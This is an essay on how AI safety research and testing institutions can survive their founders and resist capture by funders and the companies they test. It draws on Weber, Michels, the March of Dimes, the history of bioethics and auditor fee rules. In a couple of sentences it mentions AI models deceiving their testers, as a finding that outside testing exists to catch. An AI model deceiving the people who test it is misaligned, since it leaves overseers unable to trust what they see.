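# Building AI safety institutions that outlast their founders and resist capture

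## What does it take for an institution to last and stay independent?

An institution is an organisation, or a settled set of rules, that goes on working when the people in it change. The US Supreme Court, for example, goes on deciding cases as justices retire or die and others take their seats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* describes an institution as a structure of positions, with tasks and rules attached, that people pass through. Huntington (1968), in *Political Order in Changing Societies*, remarked that Harvard is much more of an institution than a newly opened suburban high school, though both are organisations, because Harvard has had time to become stable and people have come to value it for its own sake.

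People who worry about harm from advanced AI have been founding research groups for about 25 years, and have more recently set up testing institutes and standards projects. They want these organizations to outlast their founders and to keep giving honest verdicts on companies that have far more money than the organizations do. Most of the evidence on whether this is possible comes from older fields such as medicine, accounting and government.

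People may want to preserve a way of thinking, which may have no single organisation behind it. The sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross call the effort to spread one a scientific or intellectual movement, which they define most briefly as a collective effort to pursue a research programme against resistance from other scholars (quoted in *Mechanisms and intellectual movements*, 2014). Women's studies, for which universities began to create degree programmes in the 1970s, is an example. Frickel and Gross hold that such movements are temporary, so any part that lasts must take another form, such as a department or a journal. A standards body is more formal. It writes shared technical or safety requirements and keeps them up to date. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants does this for auditors, and its *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021) covers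 what an auditor must do when too much of its income comes from one client.

Succession is the handover of authority and know-how from founders to their successors. Huntington thought that nobody can tell whether an organisation is adaptable while its first leaders are still in charge, and he gave more weight to a change of generation than to a change of leader. In the Soviet Communist Party, the change of generation came with Khrushchev, because Stalin belonged to the same generation as Lenin.

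An institution meant to serve the public is captured when it comes to serve the interests of those it judges or depends on. For regulators, Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, also require that the industry intended this shift and acted to bring it about, since a rule can benefit an industry by accident. The closest they come to a proven American case is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline business, and they have doubts even about that one.

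Mission drift is a gradual change in what an organisation pursues, and it can happen without outside pressure. The YMCA began in the mid-nineteenth century as an evangelical body for converting young single men who had moved to industrial cities. By Huntington's account, it came to offer general services to Catholics, Jews, old men and women as well. He admired this as adaptability, though the founders might have seen it as drift. One defence against drift is entrenchment, which means making a rule or purpose hard for later leaders, owners or members to change. US federal law is partly entrenched because a repeal has to get through two chambers, the filibuster and a possible presidential veto, but these obstacles protect bad laws as much as good ones.

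### Survival, purpose and independence

An organisation can close, stop doing what its founders wanted, or lose its independent judgement, and any one of these can happen without the other two. One that has lasted fifty years may therefore have lost its original purpose or its independence.

The March of Dimes is an organisation that outlived its purpose. President Franklin Roosevelt created it in 1938, as the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, to fight polio. *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) recounts how the foundation's head, Basil O'Connor, saw by 1951 that a vaccine was coming and hired a man to be "in charge of worrying" about the foundation's future. Gallup surveyed 2,000 people for the foundation, and the staff drew up 28 criteria for a new cause. Jonas Salk's vaccine was declared safe and effective in April 1955. The foundation stayed open and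 in 1958 took on arthritis and birth defects, among other things, but the public thought its job was finished. Donations fell for ten years from a peak of more than $64 million, and by 1959 the chapters in half the states were insolvent. Recovery began only in 1965, when the foundation narrowed its work to birth defects. Nothing dishonest happened, but the planners had started with a fundraising and volunteer organisation and looked for a disease for it to fight, whereas Roosevelt had started with the disease.

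Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to analyse scientific and technical questions, and ended its funding in 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Assessment in Congress* (2006). By the time the office closed that September, it had produced hundreds of publications and governments abroad had widely copied it. From 2002, Congress directed its auditing arm, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to carry out technology assessments. Sargent (2020), in *The Office of Technology Assessment*, counts 16 of them up to 2019, when the GAO set up a dedicated office and planned to raise its staff of analysts from 49 to 140. The original office's purpose survived its closure, but with a gap of seven years and then, for a long while, about one report a year.

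Independence is harder to see from outside than survival, because an organisation can lose its independence without changing its name or stated task. Credit-rating agencies are the usual example. Bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds. This arrangement undermined public trust in ratings during the 2008 financial crisis, but the agencies survived and still rate bonds.

An institution can also come close to being abolished for showing independent judgement. The US Agency for Health Care Policy and Research, which Congress created in 1989, paid for a review of the evidence on low-back pain. The reviewers found nothing to support spinal fusion surgery and noted that complications were common. According to a *Health Affairs* passage reprinted in The New Republic's *The North American Spine Society Has A Track Record*, the surgeons' society attacked both the review and the treatment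 guideline that drew on it. One back surgeon set up a lobbying group and organised a letter-writing campaign to Congress, where one of the representatives he won over employed a patient of his. The agency had always maintained that its guidelines were only starting points for doctors to adapt, as the magazine Managed Care (1999) reported, but it still narrowly escaped elimination in 1995. In 1999 Congress renewed it with overwhelming support under a new mandate and name, according to *AHCPR And The Changing Politics Of Health Services Research* (2003). In between, it had stopped publishing guidelines. In Government Executive's *Reinventing a Health Agency* (1997), its new administrator described this as a reinvention that would give the agency a bigger voice. Perhaps it did, but the agency survived without the activity that had provoked the attack. The surgeons had never funded the agency,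 but they were able to put pressure on it through Congress, which did.

None of this shows whether an institution's ideas are correct. Frickel told Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, that it is largely a mistake to think the best new ideas drive science. On his theory, a good idea is necessary but not enough, and ideas win when their champions build networks and alliances. One of his examples is the movement to deny climate change, which organised earlier than the scientists did and blocked policy. If he is right, any method for making a field durable will also work for a mistaken field, and AI safety researchers can't treat their field's growth as evidence that they have understood the problem.

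Old age is weak evidence as well. Huntington suggested, purely as an illustration, that an organisation might have a 50% chance of surviving its first serious challenge, then 75%, 87.5% and 93.75% for the next three. At those rates, about 31% of organisations would survive all four challenges, and most of those that failed would do so at the first. (His other guess, that a hundred-year-old organisation is a hundred times likelier than a one-year-old to survive the coming year, cannot be right, since it would give the young one a chance of 1% at best.) Even if survival does get easier, that could be because organisations learn from their crises or because the fragile ones have already failed, and a founder could copy only the learning.

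### AI safety research and AI safety standards

AI safety research studies how AI models can cause harm and how to prevent it. It includes alignment (getting a model to act in accordance with human values), testing models for dangerous abilities, and studying their inner workings. Universities and government institutes, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department, do some of it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how AI companies and nonprofits do a growing share because universities cannot match their money or speed. All of these organizations have people they need to please. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff combed research papers for unflattering implications, and that this shaped which projects people took on. Nonprofits such as Apollo Research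 and Redwood Research avoid that review but rely on a small circle of donors. One of these, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024 (it is also Transformer's main funder). Nonprofit staff also often have close friends, former colleagues or partners inside the companies. So if a company's own researchers find that a model deceives its testers, the public can count on hearing about it only if someone outside, with no job or grant at stake, can find the same thing and publish it.

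AI safety standards are shared requirements for which dangers to test for, how to run the tests and what result should hold a model back. Companies write rules for themselves, academics and nonprofits propose tests, and government institutes and standards bodies try to turn these into common standards. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body that would examine frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones, up to thirty days before release. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which brokerage firms fund and a government agency supervises. By September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning such a body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, objected that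 outside testers at that time saw a model only when its developer chose to let them, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. Most of the expertise is also in the private sector. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know more than their regulators and a few firms hold most of the resources, all of which are true of AI. Officials who know they lack expertise ask those who have it, mostly the companies. An outside tester with real access to the models gives officials someone else to ask.

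### An invented testing institute

Suppose a 20-person institute tests models from four AI companies before release and publishes the results. It spends $5 million a year, of which one donor gives $3 million and smaller donors give the rest.

When the founder of an AI safety institute leaves, it loses the person who negotiated access with each company and settled the hard calls, such as whether a model that refuses a dangerous request 97 times out of 100 has passed. The institute will keep working if the access agreements are in its own name, somebody has written down the reasoning behind past verdicts, and a deputy has already signed a few reports. Whether it stays honest depends more on who picks the next director. Although no company has a seat on the board, the trustees know that any of them could refuse access at the next release. They may therefore drift towards the candidate the companies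 find easiest to deal with, even if nobody asks them to. Access agreements that run for several years past the handover would remove most of that pressure.

A year later the large donor changes its priorities, and the institute loses $3 million. A reserve would give it time to adjust. The polio foundation survived its own collapse in donations by merging chapters and ending its aid to patients, but it had 3,100 chapters to work with, and the institute has 20 people. Having more donors would help if they decide independently, but AI safety donors who share advisers and a worldview may well leave in the same year. Then a foundation offers $1 million for studies of AI and employment. The work is decent and nobody is pressuring the institute to accept, but taking the money would turn it into something other than a testing institute. Trustees who had agreed beforehand which tests they would give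 up last would at least notice that they were making a choice.

Now one of the four companies offers $3 million a year, which would restore the old budget and make up 60% of it. The IESBA code for auditors doesn't bind anyone who tests AI models, but it is a useful yardstick. Under the code, when a client of public importance supplies more than 15% of an audit firm's fees for two years running, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review its work before it issues its opinion. After five such years, it must normally resign as that client's auditor. The company's share of the institute's budget would be four times that threshold. With $2 million coming in from elsewhere, the institute could take only about $350,000 a year from the company and stay at 15%.

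The institute could make a counter-offer. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would let industry pay for shared testing equipment but not for writing standards, and the institute might ask all four companies to pay into a common fund on those terms. It could also ask for a fixed sum over five years that the company cannot cancel, a right to publish without the company's approval, and access that does not depend on the grant. If the company refuses, the trustees can run a much smaller institute on $2 million, or close it and preserve its purpose by handing the test methods to a university. The auditors' code allows a firm to stay on past five years for a compelling public reason, such as a lack of viable alternatives, if a regulator or professional body agrees. The trustees could make the same argument, since few others can do this testing, but they would have no such body to ask.

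If the institute takes the $3 million as offered, its staff will choose next year's tests knowing that the funder pays more than half of their salaries. They may skip tests the funder would dislike, and that damage may never appear in a report, because outside reviewers would check only the tests that the institute ran.

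## What happens when the founders leave?

When the founder of the hypothetical institute left, it lost the trust of four companies and the reasoning behind its difficult verdicts. Sociologists have written mostly about the trust, or more broadly about what happens to a founder's authority. The classic account is by Max Weber, a German sociologist who died in 1920.

### How a founder's authority becomes an office

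Weber, in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, asked why people accept an authority as legitimate. They may be following rules, as when they obey a tax official, or keeping to tradition, as when they obey a hereditary chief. Or they may be devoted to one exceptional person, which Weber called charismatic authority. In its pure form, a charismatic leader has followers and no officials. Nobody has a salary, a career or fixed duties, the leader decides each case afresh, and the group lives on gifts. (An AI safety nonprofit in its first year, with five friends and one donor, isn't far off.)

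Weber thought this could not last. Charismatic authority depends on belief, and a leader who keeps failing loses it. The followers want the community to go on, and the leader's staff want this even more, because they also want families, incomes and a secure place in society. A few enthusiasts will live for the cause alone, but most people must eventually make a living from it, or the movement falls apart. These interests come into the open when the leader goes and somebody has to take over. Weber listed six ways of finding a successor:

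- The followers search for someone with the right signs, as Tibetan Buddhists search for the child in whom the Dalai Lama has been reborn.
- They leave the choice to an oracle or to lots. Saul is said to have become king of Israel this way.
- The leader names a successor and the followers accept the choice.
- The leader's staff identify the right person and the community accepts. Weber traced the coronation of kings and bishops back to this.
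- The position passes to a relative.
- A ritual passes the leader's special quality to someone new, as ordination does for priests.

However the successor is chosen, people gradually stop asking whether the new leader is exceptional and ask whether the appointment was correct, which is why a dull king is still accepted as king. Weber called this change routinisation. Meanwhile, the staff start to use training and eligibility tests to control who may join them. Weber remarked that a founder can refuse such tests, but a successor who owes the job to the staff cannot. He added in *Economy and Society* that the change usually involves conflict, because people do not easily forget their personal claims on the founder.

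Weber's examples are mostly kings, prophets and priests, and he warned that pure cases are rare in history. But his point about motives also applies to a research institute, where the people who most want the organisation to continue are usually the people it pays.

### The polio foundation after the vaccine

When Franklin Roosevelt, the founder of the March of Dimes, died in 1945, the handover caused little trouble because his former law partner, Basil O'Connor, was already running the foundation. The polio vaccine caused more trouble because it achieved the foundation's original goal. The staff had jobs to lose and looked for another cause, but many donors stopped giving.

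The foundation's leaders chose the eventual move to birth defects openly and had a good reason to stop their previous work, so it wasn't drift in the usual sense. Polio patients had the best complaint, because they still needed care when the foundation ended its aid to them. Birth defects were a worthy cause, and the foundation brought volunteers and fundraising experience to it. The move saved the organisation, but calling it a greater success would require evidence that the foundation's later work did more for babies than a new charity would have done with the same money.

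An AI safety institute's problem is unlikely to end as cleanly as polio did, but its favourite test may well become obsolete within a year. The staff who built that test will then have the same reason to find another use for it.

### Why leaders are hard to remove

Robert Michels, a younger sociologist, was more worried about the leaders. His main case was the German Social Democrats. According to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024), they were the first socialist party with a million members, and Michels belonged to the party from 1902 to 1907. If a few people could take control of a party that believed in equality, other organisations were unlikely to do better.

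Michels begins his argument in *Oligarchy* with the size of organizations. Ten thousand members can't meet for every decision, so they send delegates. At first, the members control them closely. In the early Italian farm workers' movement, a league's negotiator needed a written authority signed by every member before he could talk to employers about wages. Some early English unions chose delegates by rotation or by lot. As the work gets harder, delegates have to understand law, budgets and parliamentary procedure, so members start choosing them for ability and paying them to do the job full time.

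By this stage the members cannot easily replace their leaders, and the leaders know it. When a member of the General Association of German Workers proposed a change to its rules in 1864, its president, Ferdinand Lassalle, threatened to resign, and the association expelled the member. In 1906, after a dispute with party members over a general strike, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned, and voters re-elected all but three of them. People who hold an office for long enough also come to think of it as their property. In parts of the German party, leaders took turns nominating one another as delegates to congresses. A member of eight or ten years could still count as "young", and newcomers had to wait a long time before anyone listened to them.

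"Who says organization, says oligarchy," Michels concluded. He thought the main cause was that members could not do without their leaders' expertise.

This claim is too strong to be a law. It rests largely on socialist parties and on anecdotes that Michels picked himself. He also conceded that members can replace one set of leaders with another, and that education makes people better at controlling their leaders. Jacobin calls him a flawed theorist and grants only that large parties at least tend to fall under the control of their paid officials. Most research institutes have no voting members who could lose control, but they do have people who alone know how to do the job, and the founder is normally the extreme case. A founder who threatened to resign over a disputed safety verdict would have roughly the same power over the trustees as Lassalle had over his members.

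### Handing over power and handing over skill

Samo Burja, who writes about how institutions work and decay, splits succession into two handovers, one of power and one of skill. A successor needs control of the money and staff, as well as recognition from outsiders. They also need to be able to steer the institution and rebuild parts of it when circumstances change. Burja compares someone with both power and skill to a pilot.

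Succession at the invented institute has four possible results. If the new director gets both the founder's power and skill, the institute can still negotiate with companies and design new tests. If the director gets the power without the skill, the institute may keep publishing reports in the old format while the models change, or the director may break something that only the founder understood. If a deputy has the skill but not the power, they can see what is going wrong but can't fix it, and will probably leave. If nobody gets either, the institute runs on habit until something happens that its procedures don't cover. Burja thinks that failed successions have left many large companies and government agencies running more or less automatically, with nobody able to renew them.

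There is a little evidence that a founder's power is not always matched by skill. *Founder Succession*, which draws on 15 chief executives of small private firms, reports that how long founders stayed in charge had no relationship to their firm's size, growth rate or range of products. It often depended on whether they had enough ownership and family influence to decide when to leave. With only 15 cases, the study could easily have missed a real relationship. The American Association for Physician Leadership's *Leading After the Founder* (2026) puts the risk of failure or poor performance after a founder is replaced at two to three times the level for other changes of chief executive. That figure comes from people who advise on such handovers, and some of the gap may arise because firms that still have their founders tend to be younger and smaller.

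When Burja's argument appeared on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk, one commenter objected that plenty of groups have no pilot. In most church congregations, for example, the leaders answer to the members, and shared beliefs make the group effective. In large bodies, dozens or thousands of long-serving people share power, and none of them is essential. The commenter thought that even start-ups fail more often from outgrowing what one leader can oversee than from succession. Another reader complained that Burja had given no real examples of handovers to test the theory.

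Both complaints seem fair. The first shows that an organisation can last without a pilot, provided its members agree on what to do and the task changes little from year to year. That is less reassuring for a body that has to decide this month whether to accept $3 million from a company it tests. Shared beliefs might settle the question, but only if people had already worked out what those beliefs implied. Having a pilot does not guarantee survival, though. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024 with its founder still in charge. And the internet's system of names and numbers depended on Jon Postel for decades but carried on after he died.

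It can also be worse for an institution to survive its founders than to close when they leave. *Do not conquer what you cannot defend*, a post by someone who works in the AI safety movement, warns that when capable people unite many powers to fix a real problem and then lose control of what they built, its collapse can do more damage than anything that existed before. By that argument, a founder who can't arrange a decent succession should build something smaller.

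### Do organisations get safer with age?

In 1965 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe proposed that new organisations die more often than old ones, which he called the liability of newness. Members of new organisations are often strangers who have to find money quickly and face "new roles, which have to be learned" (quoted in *Liability of Newness*). From the 1980s researchers tested the idea on many kinds of organisation, and many found that death rates fell with age, even after they allowed for size. Others found that the risk started low, rose during the first months as organisations used up their initial resources, and only then fell, a pattern they called a liability of adolescence.

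Yang and Aldrich (2017), in *"The Liability of Newness" Revisited*, argued that almost all earlier researchers had begun tracking firms too late. Those researchers had taken their firms from public registers, and a firm has already survived its first struggles by the time it registers. Yang and Aldrich used a US survey that screened 31,845 people in 2005 to find those who were just starting to set up a business. The survey team enrolled 1,214 of them and recorded when each took steps such as buying materials or earning a first dollar.

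Yang and Aldrich found that early failure was much more common than previous studies had found. Few of the advantages that founders started with reduced it. It mattered more whether they went on to raise more money, establish routines and get outsiders to recognise the business as separate from its owners. This held after adjusting for financial performance. But people probably work harder on a venture they can see is promising, so some of that activity may be a result of the business doing well rather than a cause.

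These were new businesses whose founders were mostly still there, so the numbers don't measure how risky a handover is. But a handover does bring back some of the problems of a new organization. The new director has to learn the role, and outsiders have to decide whether they trust the institute or only trusted its previous director.

### When eminent scientists die

The evidence from research is closer to an experiment. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at an average age of 61. For each paper that one of these scientists had led in their last five years, the study used a National Library of Medicine algorithm to collect other papers on the same topic, which produced 3,076 small subfields. It compared these with 31,142 subfields built in the same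 way around similar papers by eminent scientists of about the same age who had not died.

After a star scientist died, their former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, relative to the comparison group. Everyone else published 8.6% more. The co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers, so the subfield did not shrink. Both changes grew over the following years.

The newcomers' papers were disproportionately influential. Contributions from people who had never worked with the star rose by about 38% among the most-cited 1% of papers, but showed no clear rise among the bottom three-quarters. Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, rather than from the star's established rivals. These newcomers worked on the subfield's central topics but drew on newer literature from outside it, and many did not cite the star.

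Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had stayed away because they didn't want to challenge a leading scientist. Few of the stars were in a position to block them. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals. After a star died, outsiders' output rose by about 13% if the star had been cited more than the median. For less-cited stars, the rise was about 4% and could have been chance.

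A star's collaborators could also keep outsiders out of the field. Outsiders' output showed no sign of growth where more of the star's co-authors had sat on grant panels, but rose by about 14% elsewhere. These breakdowns are correlations, and weaker evidence than the main result. In an earlier version of the paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that star scientists "hold on to their exalted position a bit too long".

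They also caution against applying the results to sciences that are organised differently from biomedicine, which has many small, narrow topics. Death also removes a scientist completely, whereas a retired founder can still join the board. Still, the result is awkward for anyone who wants a founder's way of thinking to last. The people who best knew the scientist's way of thinking produced less in the area after the death, and the area did well under people trained elsewhere. AI safety, with its small circle of donors, may be closer to the subfields that stayed closed to outsiders.

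### Planning a handover

Founders can leave at any time because of illness, quarrels or better offers, so even someone who expects AI to transform the world within a few years has reason to want a succession plan.

Writing down methods is the easiest precaution. The routines that helped new businesses survive were ones people could repeat without working them out again. For the testing institute, a record of each borderline verdict, including the arguments that lost, would be more useful than a rulebook, because the next model will probably misbehave in some way the rules don't cover. Records won't preserve everything the founders know. The dead scientists' co-authors had worked beside them, sometimes for years, and still published a fifth less in the area after the deaths, though lost funding or a change of interests may explain part of that.

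Deputies need to make decisions that the founder does not remake. A deputy who negotiates access with one company and signs some of the reports gains both skill and power while the founder is still there to answer questions. This also makes a founder's threat to resign much less frightening. *Succession Planning*, a practical guide for people who run projects, advises leaders to write down what they will hand over and when, to hand it over gradually, and not to pick the successor alone, because the project probably needs something different by then. Weber gives another reason for founders not to pick alone. A successor named by the founder gets legitimacy from that choice, and may find it hard to admit that the founder was wrong.

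Fixed terms of office would stop long service from turning into a right to the job. The support for them here is Michels's reasoning and anecdotes, not a measured effect, and one anecdote shows how leaders can get around them. In it, German party officials took turns as delegates, but only among themselves. A term limit does little unless someone outside the circle can get the job, and it does harm if it forces out the only person who knows how to do the work, so it makes sense to train the deputies first.

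Founders may find it hardest to make room for people who disagree with them, although the quantitative evidence is strongest for this step. An institute could pay outsiders to attack its test methods and publish what they find. A funder could fill most of a grant panel with people who have never worked with the field's leading figures. In the life sciences, newcomers mostly kept to the subfield's central questions and brought different ideas to them, which offers some reassurance to founders who fear that newcomers will change the organisation's purpose. So a founder might make the organisation's central question hard to change (whether a model deceives the people testing it, for example) and leave every current answer open to challenge, including the founder's own.

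## How are new research fields built on purpose?

Even a carefully planned handover can leave trustees with few candidates for the next director. If the founder's institute is the only place where anyone can learn the work, most of those candidates will be the founder's friends. A research field gives trustees more choice by training people who don't depend on any one institute. Field-building means deliberately creating such a field through jobs, training, journals, meetings and grants.

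### A theory of intellectual movements

Frickel and Gross (2005) set out the best-known theory of how fields change in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*. They wanted to explain when an intellectual movement is likely to appear, win prestige and become stable. Resistance from other scholars is an important part of their definition of a movement, because researchers whose ideas nobody opposes can carry on with ordinary science. A movement also has some organisation and a programme that its core members consciously share. It is political because it competes for jobs, money and attention that other scholars already have.

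Frickel and Gross make four predictions, all with other things being equal. One is that movements start where high-status scholars have complaints about the main ideas of their field. Breaking with the mainstream can ruin a career, so it is easier for someone with a secure post and a reputation. One of their examples, according to *R5* (2023), a set of reading notes on the paper, is the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, whose opposition to the dominant theorist Talcott Parsons led to a new school of sociology. Evidence that movements start just as often in fields whose leading figures are content would count against the prediction.

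They also expect movements to do better with access to resources, especially money and places to publish. A shortage of academic jobs can help at first, because frustrated young scholars are more willing to dissent, but members eventually need secure jobs. If well-funded movements failed as often as poorly funded ones, the prediction would be wrong. Success also attracts money, so a fair test would have to measure funding before a movement took off.

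Movements should also grow faster when members have places to meet possible recruits, such as laboratories, conferences, research retreats and departments with graduate students. Several movements that spread mainly through print, among people who had never met, would be evidence against this.

The last prediction is that a movement's success depends on framing, which means presenting its ideas in terms of what people in the field already care about. This is the hardest of the four predictions to prove wrong, because once the outcome is known, anyone can explain it by saying that the message did or didn't appeal to people. A fair test would need judges to rate the messages without knowing which movements had succeeded.

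All four predictions are about likelihood, so no single movement can refute them. Frickel and Gross looked at failed movements as well as successful ones, which makes their case stronger. But *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* objects that they mostly list favourable conditions and say little about how those conditions produced the outcome in particular cases, so "general theory" is too grand a name. They also decided in advance not to use the truth of an idea to explain its success, which excludes an obvious reason some movements fail, that their ideas are false.

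Frickel told Muehlhauser in 2014 that case studies give rich detail about one instance but by design do not produce general knowledge. He wanted comparisons between disciplines and between countries, and a count of new movements over many decades. New interdisciplinary social sciences seemed to have clustered in the 1930s and again in the 1970s, but he had not yet worked out how to collect the data systematically. He thought the theory was still under development as a recipe for changing a field.

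### A funder's reading of history

Muehlhauser (2017) wrote *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted to know how to build up research on the risks of advanced AI. He read or skimmed more than 50 book-length histories of other fields and movements. His main finding was that people have already tried most of the obvious methods, and that they often work. To build an academic field, a funder can pay for workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres.

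The fields differed greatly in who paid for them, in whether the funders had a plan or just responded to requests, and in how much of the growth came from outside events. Geriatrics in the United States is close to Muehlhauser's typical case. It already had journals, textbooks and professional societies when the John A. Hartford Foundation took it up in the early 1980s. By 2012 the foundation had made 560 grants, worth $451 million, to train doctors, nurses and social workers and to fund research. Its grantees also worked to get questions about old age into medical licensing exams, which gave medical schools a reason to teach the subject. Some grants disappointed, but Muehlhauser has little doubt that the field would have grown much more slowly without them.

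### How bioethics took over from doctors

The case Muehlhauser studied most closely is bioethics, the study of ethical questions in medicine and biology. American doctors used to settle such questions among themselves. From 1903 until the 1970s, according to Baker's *Before Bioethics*, which Muehlhauser quotes at length, the American Medical Association left doctors to interpret its ethical principles by their own consciences. So when heart transplants, kidney dialysis and research scandals raised hard questions in the 1960s, the profession had no authoritative answers and little desire to develop any.

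Doctors did not want outsiders to answer the questions either. In 1968 Senator Walter Mondale held hearings on a national commission to study them. Christiaan Barnard, who had just performed the first human heart transplant, testified that the senator was "seeing ghosts where there are no ghosts", according to Open Philanthropy's notes to the report. Barnard's teacher, Owen Wangensteen, could not see how theologians, lawyers or philosophers could help.

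In 1969 the philosopher Daniel Callahan and the psychiatrist Willard Gaylin founded what became the Hastings Center, the first institute for bioethics. According to *The History of Bioethics* (Stevens, 2014), its first money was a loan from Callahan's mother. By the end of the first year it had grants from funders including the Rockefeller Foundation and the National Endowment for the Humanities. The founders stayed outside the universities and at first refused to seek corporate money. They had expected to employ five people at most, but by the end of the 1970s they employed 15. The Center's summer workshops gave many people their first systematic introduction to bioethics, and its journal became the leading one in the field.

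The Kennedy Institute of Ethics opened in July 1971 with $1.35 million from the Kennedy Foundation. *Bioethics Centers* describes how it took the opposite approach by joining a university, Georgetown, where it set up professorships and a degree programme. Within three years it had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Tom Beauchamp, who worked there, was the main author of the Belmont Report (1978), a federal commission's principles for research on human beings. The commission was a narrower version of the one Mondale had wanted, and doctors and scientists could hold no more than five of its 11 seats. At about the same time, Beauchamp and his colleague James Childress wrote a textbook, *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. There had been no market for such books because medical schools had not required ethics courses. When the schools began to do so, this one was available, and generations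 of doctors learned to discuss ethics in terms of its four principles (respect for patients' autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice).

Muehlhauser roughly estimates that all this took $10 million to $20 million in funding from the late 1960s through the 1970s, far less than the Hartford Foundation spent on geriatrics, even after adjusting for inflation. The sociologists Renée Fox and Judith Swazey, whom Open Philanthropy's notes also quote, thought bioethics would probably have been "stillborn" without foundation and federal money, but they knew of no data for a proper analysis of who had paid for what.

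The usual measure of bioethics' success is its place in medical schools. In 1972, none of the 94 schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, Baker writes, 84% did. The 84% figure is probably too high. *Bioethics Education*, an encyclopedia article, gives the same percentage from a 1985 study, but there it means schools with some kind of "human values" teaching in the first two years. *Time for a unified approach to medical ethics* (Lakhan, Hamlat and colleagues, 2009) describes it the same way, and adds that by 1989 only 43 of 127 schools, about a third, had a required ethics course, though 100 covered ethics within other courses. The growth was still impressive, since a 1974 survey had found that only six of 107 schools required any exposure to the subject. But not all of it was due to bioethicists and their funders, because in 1985 the body that accredits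 medical schools added a standard requiring them to teach ethical subjects.

### What lasted after the foundations left

Callahan recalled that none of the big national foundations kept making regular bioethics grants after the 1980s. The field survived because other people now needed bioethicists. In a 1983 survey of more than 400 hospitals, 4.3% had an ethics committee. A presidential commission then published a model law for setting them up, and by 1985, 60% of hospitals had one. In 1988 the main hospital accreditor began requiring a committee or an equivalent. A bioethicist who taught a required course or advised a hospital no longer depended on a foundation's interest. This is probably the most useful lesson for people who want a field to outlast its donors.

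The founders' way of thinking did less well. In 1975 the National Institutes of Health refused to renew a Hastings Center grant on genetic technologies, partly because reviewers saw an "antitechnological" bias in the work. They also complained that the Center had not produced guidelines for genetic screening. The Center settled into writing guidelines for technologies it assumed would go ahead, and it declined to join a lawsuit against compulsory sickle-cell screening of schoolchildren. Stevens thinks pressure from funders contributed to this, although the Center's leaders also wanted to avoid splitting its fellows into factions. Theologians, who had been among the first to work on these questions, lost influence to secular philosophers. Callahan had trouble getting the philosophers even to tolerate theologians at meetings.

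### Good planning or good timing?

Muehlhauser thinks the funders of bioethics did most of the obvious things and were lucky to have as much effect as they did. Britain's experience suggests that the luck was partly political timing. In 1967 the doctor Maurice Pappworth published *Human Guinea Pigs*, which exposed dangerous research on hospital patients who did not know they were taking part. The press coverage was favourable, but ministers left the matter to the medical profession (Chadwick and Wilson 2018, *The Emergence and Development of Bioethics in the UK*). The *British Medical Journal* called bioethics "an American trend". Bioethics took hold in Britain only in the 1980s, when governments had come to believe that professions needed outside scrutiny. In Singapore, it grew in the 1990s because the state wanted to reassure foreign companies that the country was safe for biomedical investment.

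So a scandal was not enough to create the field in Britain, and Singapore developed it without one. Scandals may also have mattered less in the United States than most histories suggest. The most infamous was the Tuskegee study, in which many poor Black men with syphilis went without treatment. The public learned of it in 1972, after both early institutes had opened. In all three countries, officials wanted ethical advice from outside medicine. American funders could not have counted on that demand, but their money meant that trained people and a textbook were ready when it came.

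Bioethics fits most of Frickel and Gross's predictions, perhaps too easily. The field had money and good places to recruit. In Britain, its advocates presented it as a way to relieve doctors of some of their responsibility. Eminent insiders did complain, including the physician Henry Beecher, who exposed 22 unethical experiments in 1966. But the most famous surgeons of the day, including Christiaan Barnard, opposed the whole idea, and most of the people who built the field came from outside medicine. Both supporters and critics of the theory can therefore find evidence in this case, which is roughly what Frickel meant about the limits of case studies.

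### Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

Muehlhauser also studied two fields that hardly grew, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. Cryonics preserves people at very low temperatures after medicine can no longer keep them alive, in the hope that future doctors will revive them. It began in the 1960s, and after about fifty years companies had preserved only some 250 people. Eric Drexler launched the idea of molecular nanotechnology in the 1980s. It would use tiny machines, called assemblers, to build objects by bonding atoms with great precision.

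Advocates of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology wrote for the general public before they had done much technical work, and they got a lot of media attention. They were also dismissive of the scientists closest to them, cryobiologists and chemists respectively. These scientists resented the publicity, and some wrongly suspected that it had brought in a lot of money. By one cryonicist's account, which may not be fair to the other side, cryobiologists called the cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue, changed their society's bylaws to keep cryonicists out, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. Drexler's defeat was more public. In December 2003 a chemistry magazine published letters in which the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley told him that molecular assembly was impossible. Two days later President Bush signed a law that allocated $3.7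 billion to nanotechnology, with none of it earmarked for Drexler's programme.

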